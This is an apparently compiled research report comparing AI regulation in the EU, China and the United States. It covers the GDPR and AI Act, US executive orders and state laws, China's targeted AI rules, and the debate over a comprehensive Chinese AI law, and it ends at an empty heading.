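# Wang Rong on AI regulation in China, the European Union and the United States

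## Wang Rong's work and the three ways of regulating AI

Wang Rong (probably 王融 in Chinese) writes on data and AI regulation and is associated with Tencent Research Institute, the policy research unit of the Chinese internet company Tencent. The European Union regulates AI through a single law that covers nearly every sector, China writes separate rules for particular technologies, and the United States relies mostly on existing agencies and the laws they already enforce.

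A limited search found no institute page, publisher's page or signed article that confirms Wang Rong's Chinese name, job at Tencent or earlier career, and no text under that name that compares AI regulation in China, the European Union and the United States. It did find *Deconstructing the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Wang, 2016), an article in Chinese in the journal 大数据 (Big Data). The catalogue entry gives neither an employer nor a Chinese name, so the author may be a different Wang Rong.

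*Deconstructing the EU General Data Protection Regulation* responds to the EU's adoption of the GDPR in April 2016, which left companies two years to prepare. The English abstract describes the law as in effect since May 25, 2018, which is impossible for an article from July 2016; a translator probably changed a future tense to a past one. According to the abstract, the article goes through the law's major changes as a reference for companies and for Chinese policymakers working on data protection. This suggests that Wang was interested in European law as material for Chinese policy, but the abstract doesn't name any part that China should copy or avoid. The article predates both the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which China adopted that August, so it cannot show what Wang thinks of either.

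腾讯研究院's *因时制宜,面向未来* (2024) is about China's mechanisms for cross-border data flows. It appears on the institute's site without an author's name, so it is not evidence of Wang Rong's views. Wang is also a common surname in this field, and Wayne Wei Wang and Chao Wang, whose work on Chinese regulation is discussed below, are different people.

### Tencent Research Institute

The institute belongs to Tencent, which has a stake in the rules. According to the author note in Porchlight Books' *Caict*, it is the company's "public strategy research unit" and draws on Tencent's products and data. Its dean, Jason Si, is a Tencent vice president who oversees the company's industry analysis and policy research, according to a biography in CUHK Law's *Jason 个人信息* (2026). An earlier biography from Stanford Law School also lists Si as Director of Public Policy, so the same person has at times led both the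 research and the company's policy work.

Tencent builds its own large AI models and released a preview of one, Hy3, in April 2026 (黄, *姚顺雨首次亮相腾讯大会*, 2026). On June 2, 2026, the DoNews technology news page *腾讯* carried a report that Tencent was seeking compliance approval for an AI agent inside its messaging app WeChat. China's rules on AI services therefore directly affect what the company can sell and when. The AI Act would do the same for any AI system Tencent offers on the EU market, because it also covers providers based outside the EU.

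A reader has reason to check the institute's factual claims and look for omissions. But the interest does not make an argument wrong, and people at a company that must comply may know more than outsiders about what compliance takes.

### Terms for comparing the rules

A horizontal law covers AI across all sectors and uses. The usual example is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. A targeted rule, which some writers call vertical, applies to a single technology or use. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists such Chinese measures, including rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022 and on generative AI from January and August 2023. China has since added another targeted rule, on human-like AI, which is the subject of VinciWorks' *China’s new AI law raises the stakes for global AI regulation*.

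Under sectoral regulation, existing agencies regulate AI by applying their own laws in their own fields. For example, a medicines regulator deals with diagnostic software and an employment regulator with hiring software. Much of American AI regulation follows this pattern, though researchers for Hong Kong's legislature (LegCo, 2025) described the United States as relying more on self-regulation and voluntary standards.

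Under a risk-based approach, lawmakers set duties according to the harm a use could cause, from no special duty up to prohibition. The AI Act is risk-based and also horizontal, meaning that it applies across sectors. It bans the uses in its highest risk category and adds no restrictions for those in its lowest, as 张, 王 and 徐 explain in *全球人工智能监管系列解读(二)*, a law firm's guide. The method depends on sorting uses correctly, and Yadav, in *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024*, counts rigid categories among the law's weaknesses.

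None of these labels fits a whole country. China's PIPL, a general law on personal data, applies to AI in every sector that processes such data. China also regulates by sector. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wayne Wei Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines autonomous driving and financial AI, where officials began with local pilot projects and moved on to national standards. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, Chinese state bodies had also announced that they meant to work towards a general AI law, though the outcome was uncertain in 2024.

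Some authors go further and attribute the three paths to differences in values. The second part of the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* links the European approach to fundamental rights and calls the American one market-driven. Such differences may explain the broad direction of policy, but they are less useful for working out what a particular company has to do, which requires reading the individual provisions.

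### An illustration: software that ranks job applicants

The following hypothetical case is not Wang's. A company receives 500 applications for a post. Its software scores every CV using a model that the supplier trained on past hires, and a recruiter reads only the 20 highest-scoring ones. Suppose the model marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and more women than men have such gaps.

In the EU, the AI Act classes the software as high-risk. Annex III covers systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and *AI Regulation in China, the US, and the EU* (2026) gives recruitment screening as an example of a high-risk use. The supplier does most of the work, before any applicant sends a CV. It has to set up a risk management process, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The employer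 must assign competent staff to that oversight, keep the system's logs, and tell applicants that it is using the software. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the part the software played. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law.

The GDPR also applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them, and the law's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The employer might argue that a recruiter makes the final choice, but that argument is weak for the 480 people whose applications nobody read. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score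 can itself be an automated decision if the firm that receives it draws strongly on it. Article 22 has exceptions, for instance where the applicant has given explicit consent, but even then the applicant can demand that a person review the decision. EU equality law also prohibits indirect sex discrimination in hiring, whether or not the employer uses software.

American federal law has no equivalent list of duties for recruitment software. The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers with at least 15 employees to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. At the first stage, an applicant can show that the scoring excludes women at a markedly higher rate, which lawyers call disparate impact, without proving that anyone intended to disadvantage them. The employer then has to show that the criterion is job-related and consistent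 with business necessity. The applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory method that the employer refused to adopt. Other statutes protect applicants aged 40 or over and applicants with disabilities.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, enforces these laws, and applicants can also sue after filing a charge with it. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but it left the statute and the private right to sue in place. Evidence is hard to get in practice, because an applicant who does not know that software ranked the CVs is unlikely to suspect the employment gap, and Title VII does not require the employer to mention it. A New York City rule partly addresses this problem. Employers there may use automated hiring tools only after an independent bias audit within the past year, and they must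 notify candidates.

In China the closest provision is Article 24 of the PIPL. An employer that uses personal information for automated decisions must make them transparent and keep the results fair. If a decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, that person can ask for an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means. Rejection for a job seems to qualify, although the law's definition of automated decision-making lists habits, interests and economic, health or credit status, and would cover employment only under an open-ended "and so on". Article 55 also requires an impact assessment beforehand, and the employer must keep the report for at least three years.

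These provisions resemble the GDPR more than the AI Act. They govern the handling of personal data, so most of the duties fall on the employer, and the supplier faces nothing like the AI Act's long list of design duties. The bias against women falls under a separate law, the Employment Promotion Law, which prohibits sex discrimination in hiring. Chao Wang describes how two authorities divide enforcement of the data rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China and local agencies concentrate on organisations that process data, here the employer. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology concentrates on app developers, which could include the supplier if it sold the ranking tool as an app.

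## Lessons from the EU's data law and AI Act

The same search found nothing by Wang Rong on the GDPR's results, the AI Act, or which European provisions China should borrow or reject. The 2016 article under Wang's name came out too early to measure the GDPR's costs. Other writers, several of them Chinese, have since debated what the GDPR achieved and whether the AI Act is worth copying.

### Results and costs of the GDPR

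Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis to process personal data. The law lists six, including the person's consent, the performance of a contract, and the organisation's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the person's own. People can see the data an organisation holds about them, have mistakes corrected and, in many cases, have the data deleted. Foreign companies must also comply if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

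The European Commission's *Two years of the GDPR* (2020) called the law an overall success and considered it premature to propose revisions. The Commission drafted the law, so its approval counts for less than an outsider's. Fang Xingdong, a Chinese commentator on internet policy, agreed with the Commission. The Financial Times had reported that the Commission's review found the GDPR hard to implement and especially burdensome for small firms and developers of new technology. Fang (2020), in *数据保护无法实现“群体免疫”*, replied that the loudest critics were the platforms with the most personal data, which naturally wanted to collect more of it at the lowest cost. Fang also thought it unrealistic to expect such a complex law to work flawlessly within two years. The point about self-interest is fair for the large platforms, but it doesn't answer the complaint about small firms, which hold little data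 and have no legal department.

There is some evidence on that complaint. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that launches of new ones fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. A fall of that size in new launches is a real loss, although some of the lost apps may have been intrusive or barely used, and a count of apps doesn't measure the value of the privacy that users gained.

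The dispute over AI is whether the fault lies in the law's text or in how authorities apply it. Arnal, in *AI at Risk in the EU*, blames the application and uses Meta as the main example. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train its AI models on public posts by adult users in the EU and the UK, after regulators in both places raised concerns. In the UK, which had kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU, Meta went ahead in September 2024, about three months after the pause. In the EU, the Irish authority supervises Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. That authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for an opinion on AI models. The board answered in December 2024, and Meta began training in the EU in May 2025, about eleven months after the pause.

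The comparison covers only one company and one dispute, but it is useful because the legal text was nearly the same in the UK and the EU. It somewhat overstates the UK's advantage. The British regulator said in September 2024 that it had not approved Meta's plan and that Meta remained responsible for showing that it complied, so some of the speed may have come from leaving the legal question open. Google's chatbot Bard had a similar but shorter delay. It opened to users in the US and the UK in March 2023 and reached the EU in July, after the Irish authority had asked for more information on data protection.

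G'sell (2025), in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, argues that the problem lies in the law's text, because core provisions on lawful processing, accuracy and erasure are difficult, perhaps impossible, to apply to generative AI. A company can delete a person's record from a database, but if it has already trained a model on that record, the information may remain in the model's parameters, with no single entry to remove. Retraining a large model for each request would be prohibitively expensive. Inaccurate output can be similarly hard to correct. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the error.

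Both explanations can be partly right, but they have different implications for China. If Arnal is right, China could adopt European data rules without the European delays, because it doesn't need to reconcile the views of 27 member states. If G'sell is right, the rules themselves cause the difficulty, so China would face it too, whoever enforced them. The erasure problem seems to fit G'sell's explanation, since reorganising regulators doesn't make a model easier to edit.

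### What China took from the GDPR

Fang wrote in 2020 that data laws in the United States, China and India all took the GDPR as their basic framework. This was an exaggeration for the United States, which has no general federal privacy law, but a good forecast for China. The first draft of the PIPL appeared that October, and the final law resembles the GDPR in its list of legal bases, individual rights and reach over foreign companies. It also allows fines of up to 5% of the previous year's turnover.

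Unlike the GDPR, the PIPL does not include legitimate interests as a legal basis for processing personal data. European companies that train AI on personal data rely heavily on that basis, because asking millions of people for consent is impractical. A Chinese company needs another basis, such as the PIPL's permission to process information that is already public within a reasonable scope. On this point the PIPL is stricter on paper than the GDPR, which it drew on. The PIPL also requires operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that handle personal data above a volume set by the regulator, to store personal data in China and to pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. The GDPR also restricts transfers, but it does not generally require companies to keep data in the EU.

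Li and Chen (2023), in *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists*, argue that this pattern doesn't fit the usual story of European influence. They compare it to a gravity assist, in which a spacecraft uses a planet's pull to pick up speed and change direction. In their view, China used the GDPR as a template for a law that looks European but serves domestic aims. The storage rules support this view, since they have more to do with security and state control over data than with anything in the European text. A shared list of rights is therefore weak evidence of how far the two systems agree.

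### How the AI Act works

The AI Act draws less on data law than on European product safety law, which requires manufacturers to show that a machine or toy is safe before selling it. *Preparing for compliance*, by Dorwart, Qu and colleagues, gives the date of the Act's publication as July 12, 2024. The original timetable phased in the Act's duties over three years.

The AI Act's prohibitions took effect first, on February 2, 2025. They include bans on harmful manipulation, social scoring, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Many of the bans are narrower than their names suggest. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools, with an exception for medical and safety purposes. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile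 or personality traits, but they may use it to support an assessment already based on facts about a crime. They may also use live facial recognition in public for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, if they have prior authorisation. A company that breaks a prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

Most of the law concerns high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as education, recruitment, credit scoring, border control and the courts. An Annex III system is not considered high-risk if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but this exception never applies to systems that profile people.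 A program that sorts incoming court documents by type would probably qualify for the exception, but one that helps a judge interpret the law would not.

Besides the risk management, data checks and documentation that apply to recruitment software, the provider must meet standards for accuracy and cybersecurity. It then checks that the system meets the requirements, a step called a conformity assessment. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this without an outside inspector. Afterwards it registers the system in an EU database, monitors its performance and reports serious incidents. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, must also examine how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it.

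Self-assessment keeps costs down, but it depends on technical standards, because engineers cannot test a system against a phrase like "an appropriate level of accuracy". European standards bodies fell behind schedule in writing these standards. To help companies that are unsure what the rules require, the law has each member state set up a regulatory sandbox, where developers try out a system under a regulator's supervision. Su and Shen (2024) single out these sandboxes as the law's representative regulatory tool in *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生“布鲁塞尔效应”吗?*, an article on whether the EU's approach to AI will spread.

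Transparency duties apply to certain systems whatever their risk category. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. Providers of image, audio, video and text generators must mark the output in a form that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Publishers don't have to disclose that a text on matters of public interest was written by AI if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A spam filter or a video game opponent usually falls under none of these rules and faces no further product requirements.

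Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act after the Commission's 2021 proposal, as generative AI spread. Since August 2, 2025, a company that puts a new model on the market has had to document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose what the law calls systemic risk.

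The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common estimate for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and stays below the line. If the developer doubles both numbers, the total rises to 2.4 × 10²⁵ and the model crosses it. The provider must then test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce any systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

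The compute rule's main attraction for legislators elsewhere is that it is easy to apply before a model has any users. But compute measures the effort that went into training and is a poor indicator of danger. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, and a model can also improve through extra computation when it is used, which the training total leaves out.

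### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed to amend both laws. The start of the AI Act's high-risk duties would depend on when standards became available, but would be no later than December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Generative AI systems on the market before August 2026 would have until February 2027 to mark their output. The proposal would also extend some concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones and give the Commission's AI Office more direct supervision over systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model. Parliament and the member states may have adopted different dates and terms, so a company should plan from the adopted text.

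The GDPR half of the package bears directly on the dispute between Arnal and G'sell. It would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and a right to object. It would also allow leftover sensitive data to stay in a training set if removing it took disproportionate effort. Neither change would remove a person's information from a trained model. The proposal to change the GDPR's text suggests that the Commission no longer thought better coordination among regulators would be enough.

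For a Chinese legislator, the delay to the high-risk duties is a warning about the order of steps more than about the duties themselves. The EU set the compliance date before the technical standards existed, then had to propose moving it. A country that borrowed the high-risk category could avoid the same trouble by writing the standards first. The GDPR, which Wang described in 2016, is also changing, so anyone who still wants to use it as a reference has to decide which version to consult.

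### Whether European rules will spread to China

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argues that a large market with strict rules and the capacity to enforce them can set standards abroad if companies cannot avoid the rules by moving, and if making a separate version for each market costs them more than following the strictest rule everywhere. Foreign legislatures may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already comply.

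The AI Act meets the last condition only in part. A company can easily show a deepfake label to users in Paris and leave it out elsewhere. Requirements that affect training are much harder to confine to Europe, since a developer that spends heavily on one model is unlikely to train a second for the European market. But it can release the model late in the EU or keep it out altogether, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. European rules on training data and testing are therefore the most likely to affect models used elsewhere, but only those from companies that want European customers.

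The lawyers Feng and Fang Yi warn in *欧盟数据治理调整下中国科创企业数据出海的合规重点*, a guide for Chinese technology firms, that privacy notices and standard contract clauses are no longer enough. European regulators now look at where training data came from and who can access it remotely. In May 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, largely because staff in China could access European users' data and the company had not shown that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's. The Italian authority had restricted DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data that January. These cases changed what Chinese exporters must do in Europe but put no duty on companies that sell only in China.

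Su and Shen doubt that the AI Act will repeat the GDPR's success. They note that the EU trails the United States and China somewhat in AI development and investment, and they expect countries with strong industries to compete through their own rules. Their conclusion is plausible, but the EU's lag supports it less than it seems to. The EU had no great internet industry when it exported its data law either, and Bradford's mechanism depends on having many customers, which Europe still has. Competition from other countries' rules is a better argument, because a government that regards AI as a strategic industry has a reason to refuse foreign rules even when its exporters follow them.

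The record so far is mixed. South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" systems, while Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the hope of a global standard with experimentalist governance, a looser idea in which the AI Act is one approach among several and jurisdictions learn from each other's results. Experimentalist governance is closer to what China did with the PIPL. Decarolis (2026), in *China Is Building an Alternative to the Brussels Effect on Data*, describes Beijing as promoting its own state-centred model while the EU simplifies its rules, so influence may also run from China to the EU.

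The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, makes a harsher criticism in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026). It calls the mandatory adoption of EU-style rules "regulatory imperialism" and argues that compliance costs make local firms less able to compete with Western ones. This argument is strongest for small countries that need access to the European market. China has a huge home market and chose what to take from the GDPR, so the case for or against borrowing a rule has to rest on whether that rule works.

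Chinese-language scholars differ on that. Su and Shen favour selective borrowing. They see broad agreement worldwide on the principles of AI governance and want Chinese rules to fit that consensus while combining general and special laws. Ling and Ma (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, see a larger difference between the Chinese and EU systems. They call the EU's approach "paternal" control, which protects fundamental rights through strong regulation, and group China with the UK under a "partner" model. This grouping usefully corrects accounts that treat China and the West as opposites, although China and the UK differ greatly in how far courts can check a regulator.

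In *人工智慧全面監管時代來臨?*, the Taiwanese legal scholar Kuo is more sceptical of a comprehensive law, warning of poorly matched rules and unforeseen side effects. Kuo invokes the Collingridge dilemma, in which lawmakers can steer a technology early in its life but don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. The AI Act's general-purpose chapter is a fair example, since the Commission drafted its proposal before ChatGPT existed and legislators had to fit the new rules into a structure designed for particular uses. In Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), the university's Yao Xu recommends that legislators move fast in small steps. Under that approach, China could adopt a single European provision, such as the marking of AI-generated content, and revise it after a year or two without reopening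 a whole statute.

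## American regulation, China's targeted rules and international coordination

The search found nothing by Wang Rong on American regulation, China's individual AI rules, a comprehensive Chinese law or international coordination. The date of any such text would matter because American federal policy reversed in January 2025. A 2024 comment on "the American approach" would concern an order that no longer applies.

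### Federal orders and existing law in the United States

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. They also promised to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content. The government had no specific penalty for a company that broke these commitments. LegCo's description of the United States as reliant on self-regulation fits these commitments better than the rest of American law.

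President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 made part of this compulsory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and directed the Department of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of safety tests. Until the department chose another threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. By the usual estimate, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The order would not have required its developer to report, but the EU would presume that the model posed systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the American threshold was 10²³ operations.

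The order didn't require developers to get a licence, and no agency could use it to block a release. Many of its instructions concerned the government's own work, such as writing testing guidelines and appointing a chief AI officer in each major agency. So even in 2024, the United States had no federal equivalent of the AI Act.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of American AI "dominance". In December 2025 he signed another order, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. But a president can't override a state statute by order. That takes Congress or a court, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against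 a ten-year freeze on state AI rules.

Older federal statutes stayed in force throughout. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever technology a company uses. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders that turn down an applicant must give specific reasons, however complex their model is.

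However, enforcement depends on who runs the agency. In 2024 the FTC obtained an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews. In December 2025 it set that order aside, citing the new administration's AI policy, although the statute was the same. Under sectoral regulation, a company therefore has to follow the agency's priorities as well as the law to know its position.

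States have meanwhile passed their own AI laws. California's law on frontier models, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024, but in August 2025 its legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026.

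The most useful American lesson for China may be that rules made without a new statute are easy to undo. Biden's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months because it rested on an executive order that the next president could cancel in a day. Chinese agencies also wrote most of their country's AI rules without a new statute, which made the rules quick to issue and leaves them easy to change.

### China's five targeted rules

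The rule on recommendation algorithms took effect on March 1, 2022. It applies to companies whose online services in mainland China use algorithms to recommend, rank, filter or generate content, or to dispatch orders. Users must be able to turn off personalised recommendations, and a platform may not use their habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Delivery platforms must protect couriers' interests when software assigns orders and sets pay. Providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also file details of the algorithm with the regulator within ten working days of launch.

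Later Chinese rules reuse the test of influence on public opinion, while the AI Act's test is possible harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) notes that Chinese regulations don't use the term "high-risk". Software that ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk in the EU, but an employer's internal tool is probably not an online information service, so China's algorithm rule would not cover it.

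The second rule, on deep synthesis, took effect on January 10, 2023. It covers services that use AI to make or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Providers must verify users' identities and put a visible label on output that could mislead the public. If a tool can edit someone's face or voice, the provider must prompt the user to obtain that person's separate consent. This is easy for the provider but offers little protection against a user who means harm, because the rule relies on the user to ask.

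The deep synthesis rule already covered generated text, but ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led the Cyberspace Administration to write a third rule, the generative AI measures. They took effect on August 15, 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property and stop illegal output. If the service can influence public opinion, they must also pass a security assessment and file the algorithm.

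The April 2023 draft was much stricter than the final text. It made providers guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data, as ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* explains, while the final text requires only effective measures to improve them. No developer could meet the draft's standard for a dataset of trillions of words. The Cyberspace Administration published the draft alone, but seven bodies issued the final version, including the science ministry and the economic planning agency. 川島 (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes the result as an abrupt turn towards innovation. The involvement of more ministries may help explain the turn, since several are responsible for industrial growth.

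Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that such rules protect the public much, and argues that much of their purpose is to signal the government's intentions and coordinate the industry's development. Two cases in 钟 (2026), in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, partly support Zhang. In September 2025 police penalised a supplier of training data that had processed face data without assessing the effect on personal information. The duty to make that assessment does protect people, but it comes from the PIPL. A month earlier, prosecutors in Shanghai had found that a company's model would produce pictures of soldiers smoking or in revealing clothes. They were concerned about the army's reputation, and no user had been harmed.

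The fourth rule, on labelling, took effect on September 1, 2025. It requires a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata that records who produced the content. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and warn viewers when they find one. China's general labelling requirement took effect before the AI Act's was due to start, so China has little need to borrow from Europe here.

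Zhong reports early results from a university team in western China, which found that users had become almost 40% more likely to question content of unknown origin. In a cross-border fake news case the team worked on, tracing the people responsible took 12 hours, compared with an earlier average of 72. Neither figure proves much, because people who doubt everything are no better at spotting fakes, and the second comparison sets a single case against an average. Zhong also notes that many short videos and livestreams still carry no label. Metadata is also easy to lose, because a screenshot of a labelled picture is a new file without the original's hidden record.

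China's newest rule, from 2026, concerns human-like services such as companion chatbots, which Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, describes as built for personalised and emotionally intense interaction. The draft of December 27, 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. The United States also writes targeted rules, but only at state level. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a reminder every three hours, but only for users the operator knows to be minors.

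Chen He, a compliance manager whose commentary ChinAI translated, expected AI companies to raise concerns about the draft, and its rule on training data was a likely target. Under an existing national standard, a chatbot provider may use people's conversations for training by default, as long as users can reach the off switch within four clicks. The draft would have required separate consent from each user first. Most people never change a default, and many would refuse if asked directly, so companies could have lost much of this data. Chen also expected the final version to differ considerably from the draft. Given what happened to the generative AI draft, the December text is a poor guide to what providers must do now.

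Officials were able to soften the generative AI draft within months because nothing else depended on it, which is some evidence for the targeted method. The drawback is that one product can fall under several rules. A companion app with a synthetic voice has to comply with the measures on generative AI and human-like services, the deep synthesis rule, the labelling rule and the PIPL. If it also recommends characters to users, the algorithm rule applies as well. Complying is harder for a start-up, which may have one person handling all of these rules, than for a large company that can assign each rule to a different team.

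### The dispute over a comprehensive AI law

Several groups of Chinese scholars have each drafted a single AI law to deal with such problems. Wang and colleagues analyse an early one, the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, which a team led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences first published in 2023. It would require a permit for AI activities on a "negative list" and only a filing for the rest. Zhejiang University published its own draft in October 2026. Scholars quoted in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) say it sets out specific rights for users and responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms.

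This is a strong argument for a comprehensive law because it doesn't depend on wanting stricter regulation. A statute could let a company file once for a product that now needs several filings. But if legislators left all the existing rules in place, the company behind the companion app would have one more law to comply with.

The legal rank of the generative AI measures also limits how courts can use them. They are a departmental rule, which stands below a statute. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted by 钟, says that if an author sues a company for training on a book, a court may consult the measures to decide how careful the company should have been, but can't use them as the direct basis for finding infringement. Chinese copyright law has no specific provision on AI training, so it remains unsettled whether such training infringes copyright. A departmental rule can also set only modest fines, and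 an agency has to rely on a statute such as the PIPL to impose heavier ones.

Liability is similarly unsettled. Internet platforms used to argue that they only supplied neutral technology and could not control how people used it. The law professor Pan Jinggui, also quoted by 钟, thinks this defence fails for generative AI because the developer chooses the training data, designs the model and filters the output. This reasoning is persuasive for a company that runs its own chatbot, but less so for a developer that releases a model's weights and cannot control how others modify it. A general law would need to treat the two differently.

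Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the academy that produced the Model Law, argues for waiting. In an interview with the newspaper Legal Daily for *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026), Zhi recommends rules for separate fields first and a unified law once conditions are right. AI in medicine and AI in logistics have little in common, and a law that tried to cover both could end up as vague principles. Meanwhile, court cases and local experiments would show legislators what works. Local law-making is already under way, and 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes it as groundwork for later national rules on AI safety.

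Zhi's test for when to legislate is hard to apply. Zhi thinks lawmakers should first understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the current rules perform. They will learn the last two from experience, but the technology keeps changing, so a cautious legislator could always say that the first condition has not been met. Zhi also wants algorithm filing and safety assessments moved from departmental rules into higher-ranking law within three to five years. Zhi therefore accepts part of the case for a statute, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about timing and breadth.

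In the same interview, Dai Xin of Peking University proposes something of a middle way, in which the law would mainly provide a framework that names the values at stake and sets out which authority decides what, and by which procedure. Detailed duties could stay in targeted rules that agencies revise as needed. Such a law would be less likely to go out of date than the AI Act, whose text lists individual high-risk uses. But it would do little for the author with a copyright claim unless legislators also amended the copyright law.

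*中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀 (Twenty-First Century), makes a sharper objection to early regulation. It argues that lawmakers who start from a list of risks treat AI as one uniform thing. The essay traces many of the risks to a mismatch between what a system can do (能) and the intelligence that should guide it (智), and proposes fitting regulation to the system and the task. The criticism of risk lists is fair, but such a mismatch is difficult to measure, and companies would still need to know which products the law covered.

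The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025, which many observers took for a pause, according to *AI Governance in Higher Education*. Earlier, MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024) quoted the legislature's motto as "tolerant, cautious and gradual" and linked the caution to competition with the United States and to industry's wish for flexibility.

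In May 2026 the State Council's new plan called for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's plan, published the same day, was more reserved. It assigned research and drafting to the responsible bodies but set no date for any review. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised on July 31 to speed up the AI law, as the technology site IT之家 reported in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). It repeated the promise on November 3. China still had no national AI statute then, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). This is a real change since 2025, but no official draft has been published, so companies can't yet plan around the law.

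### International coordination

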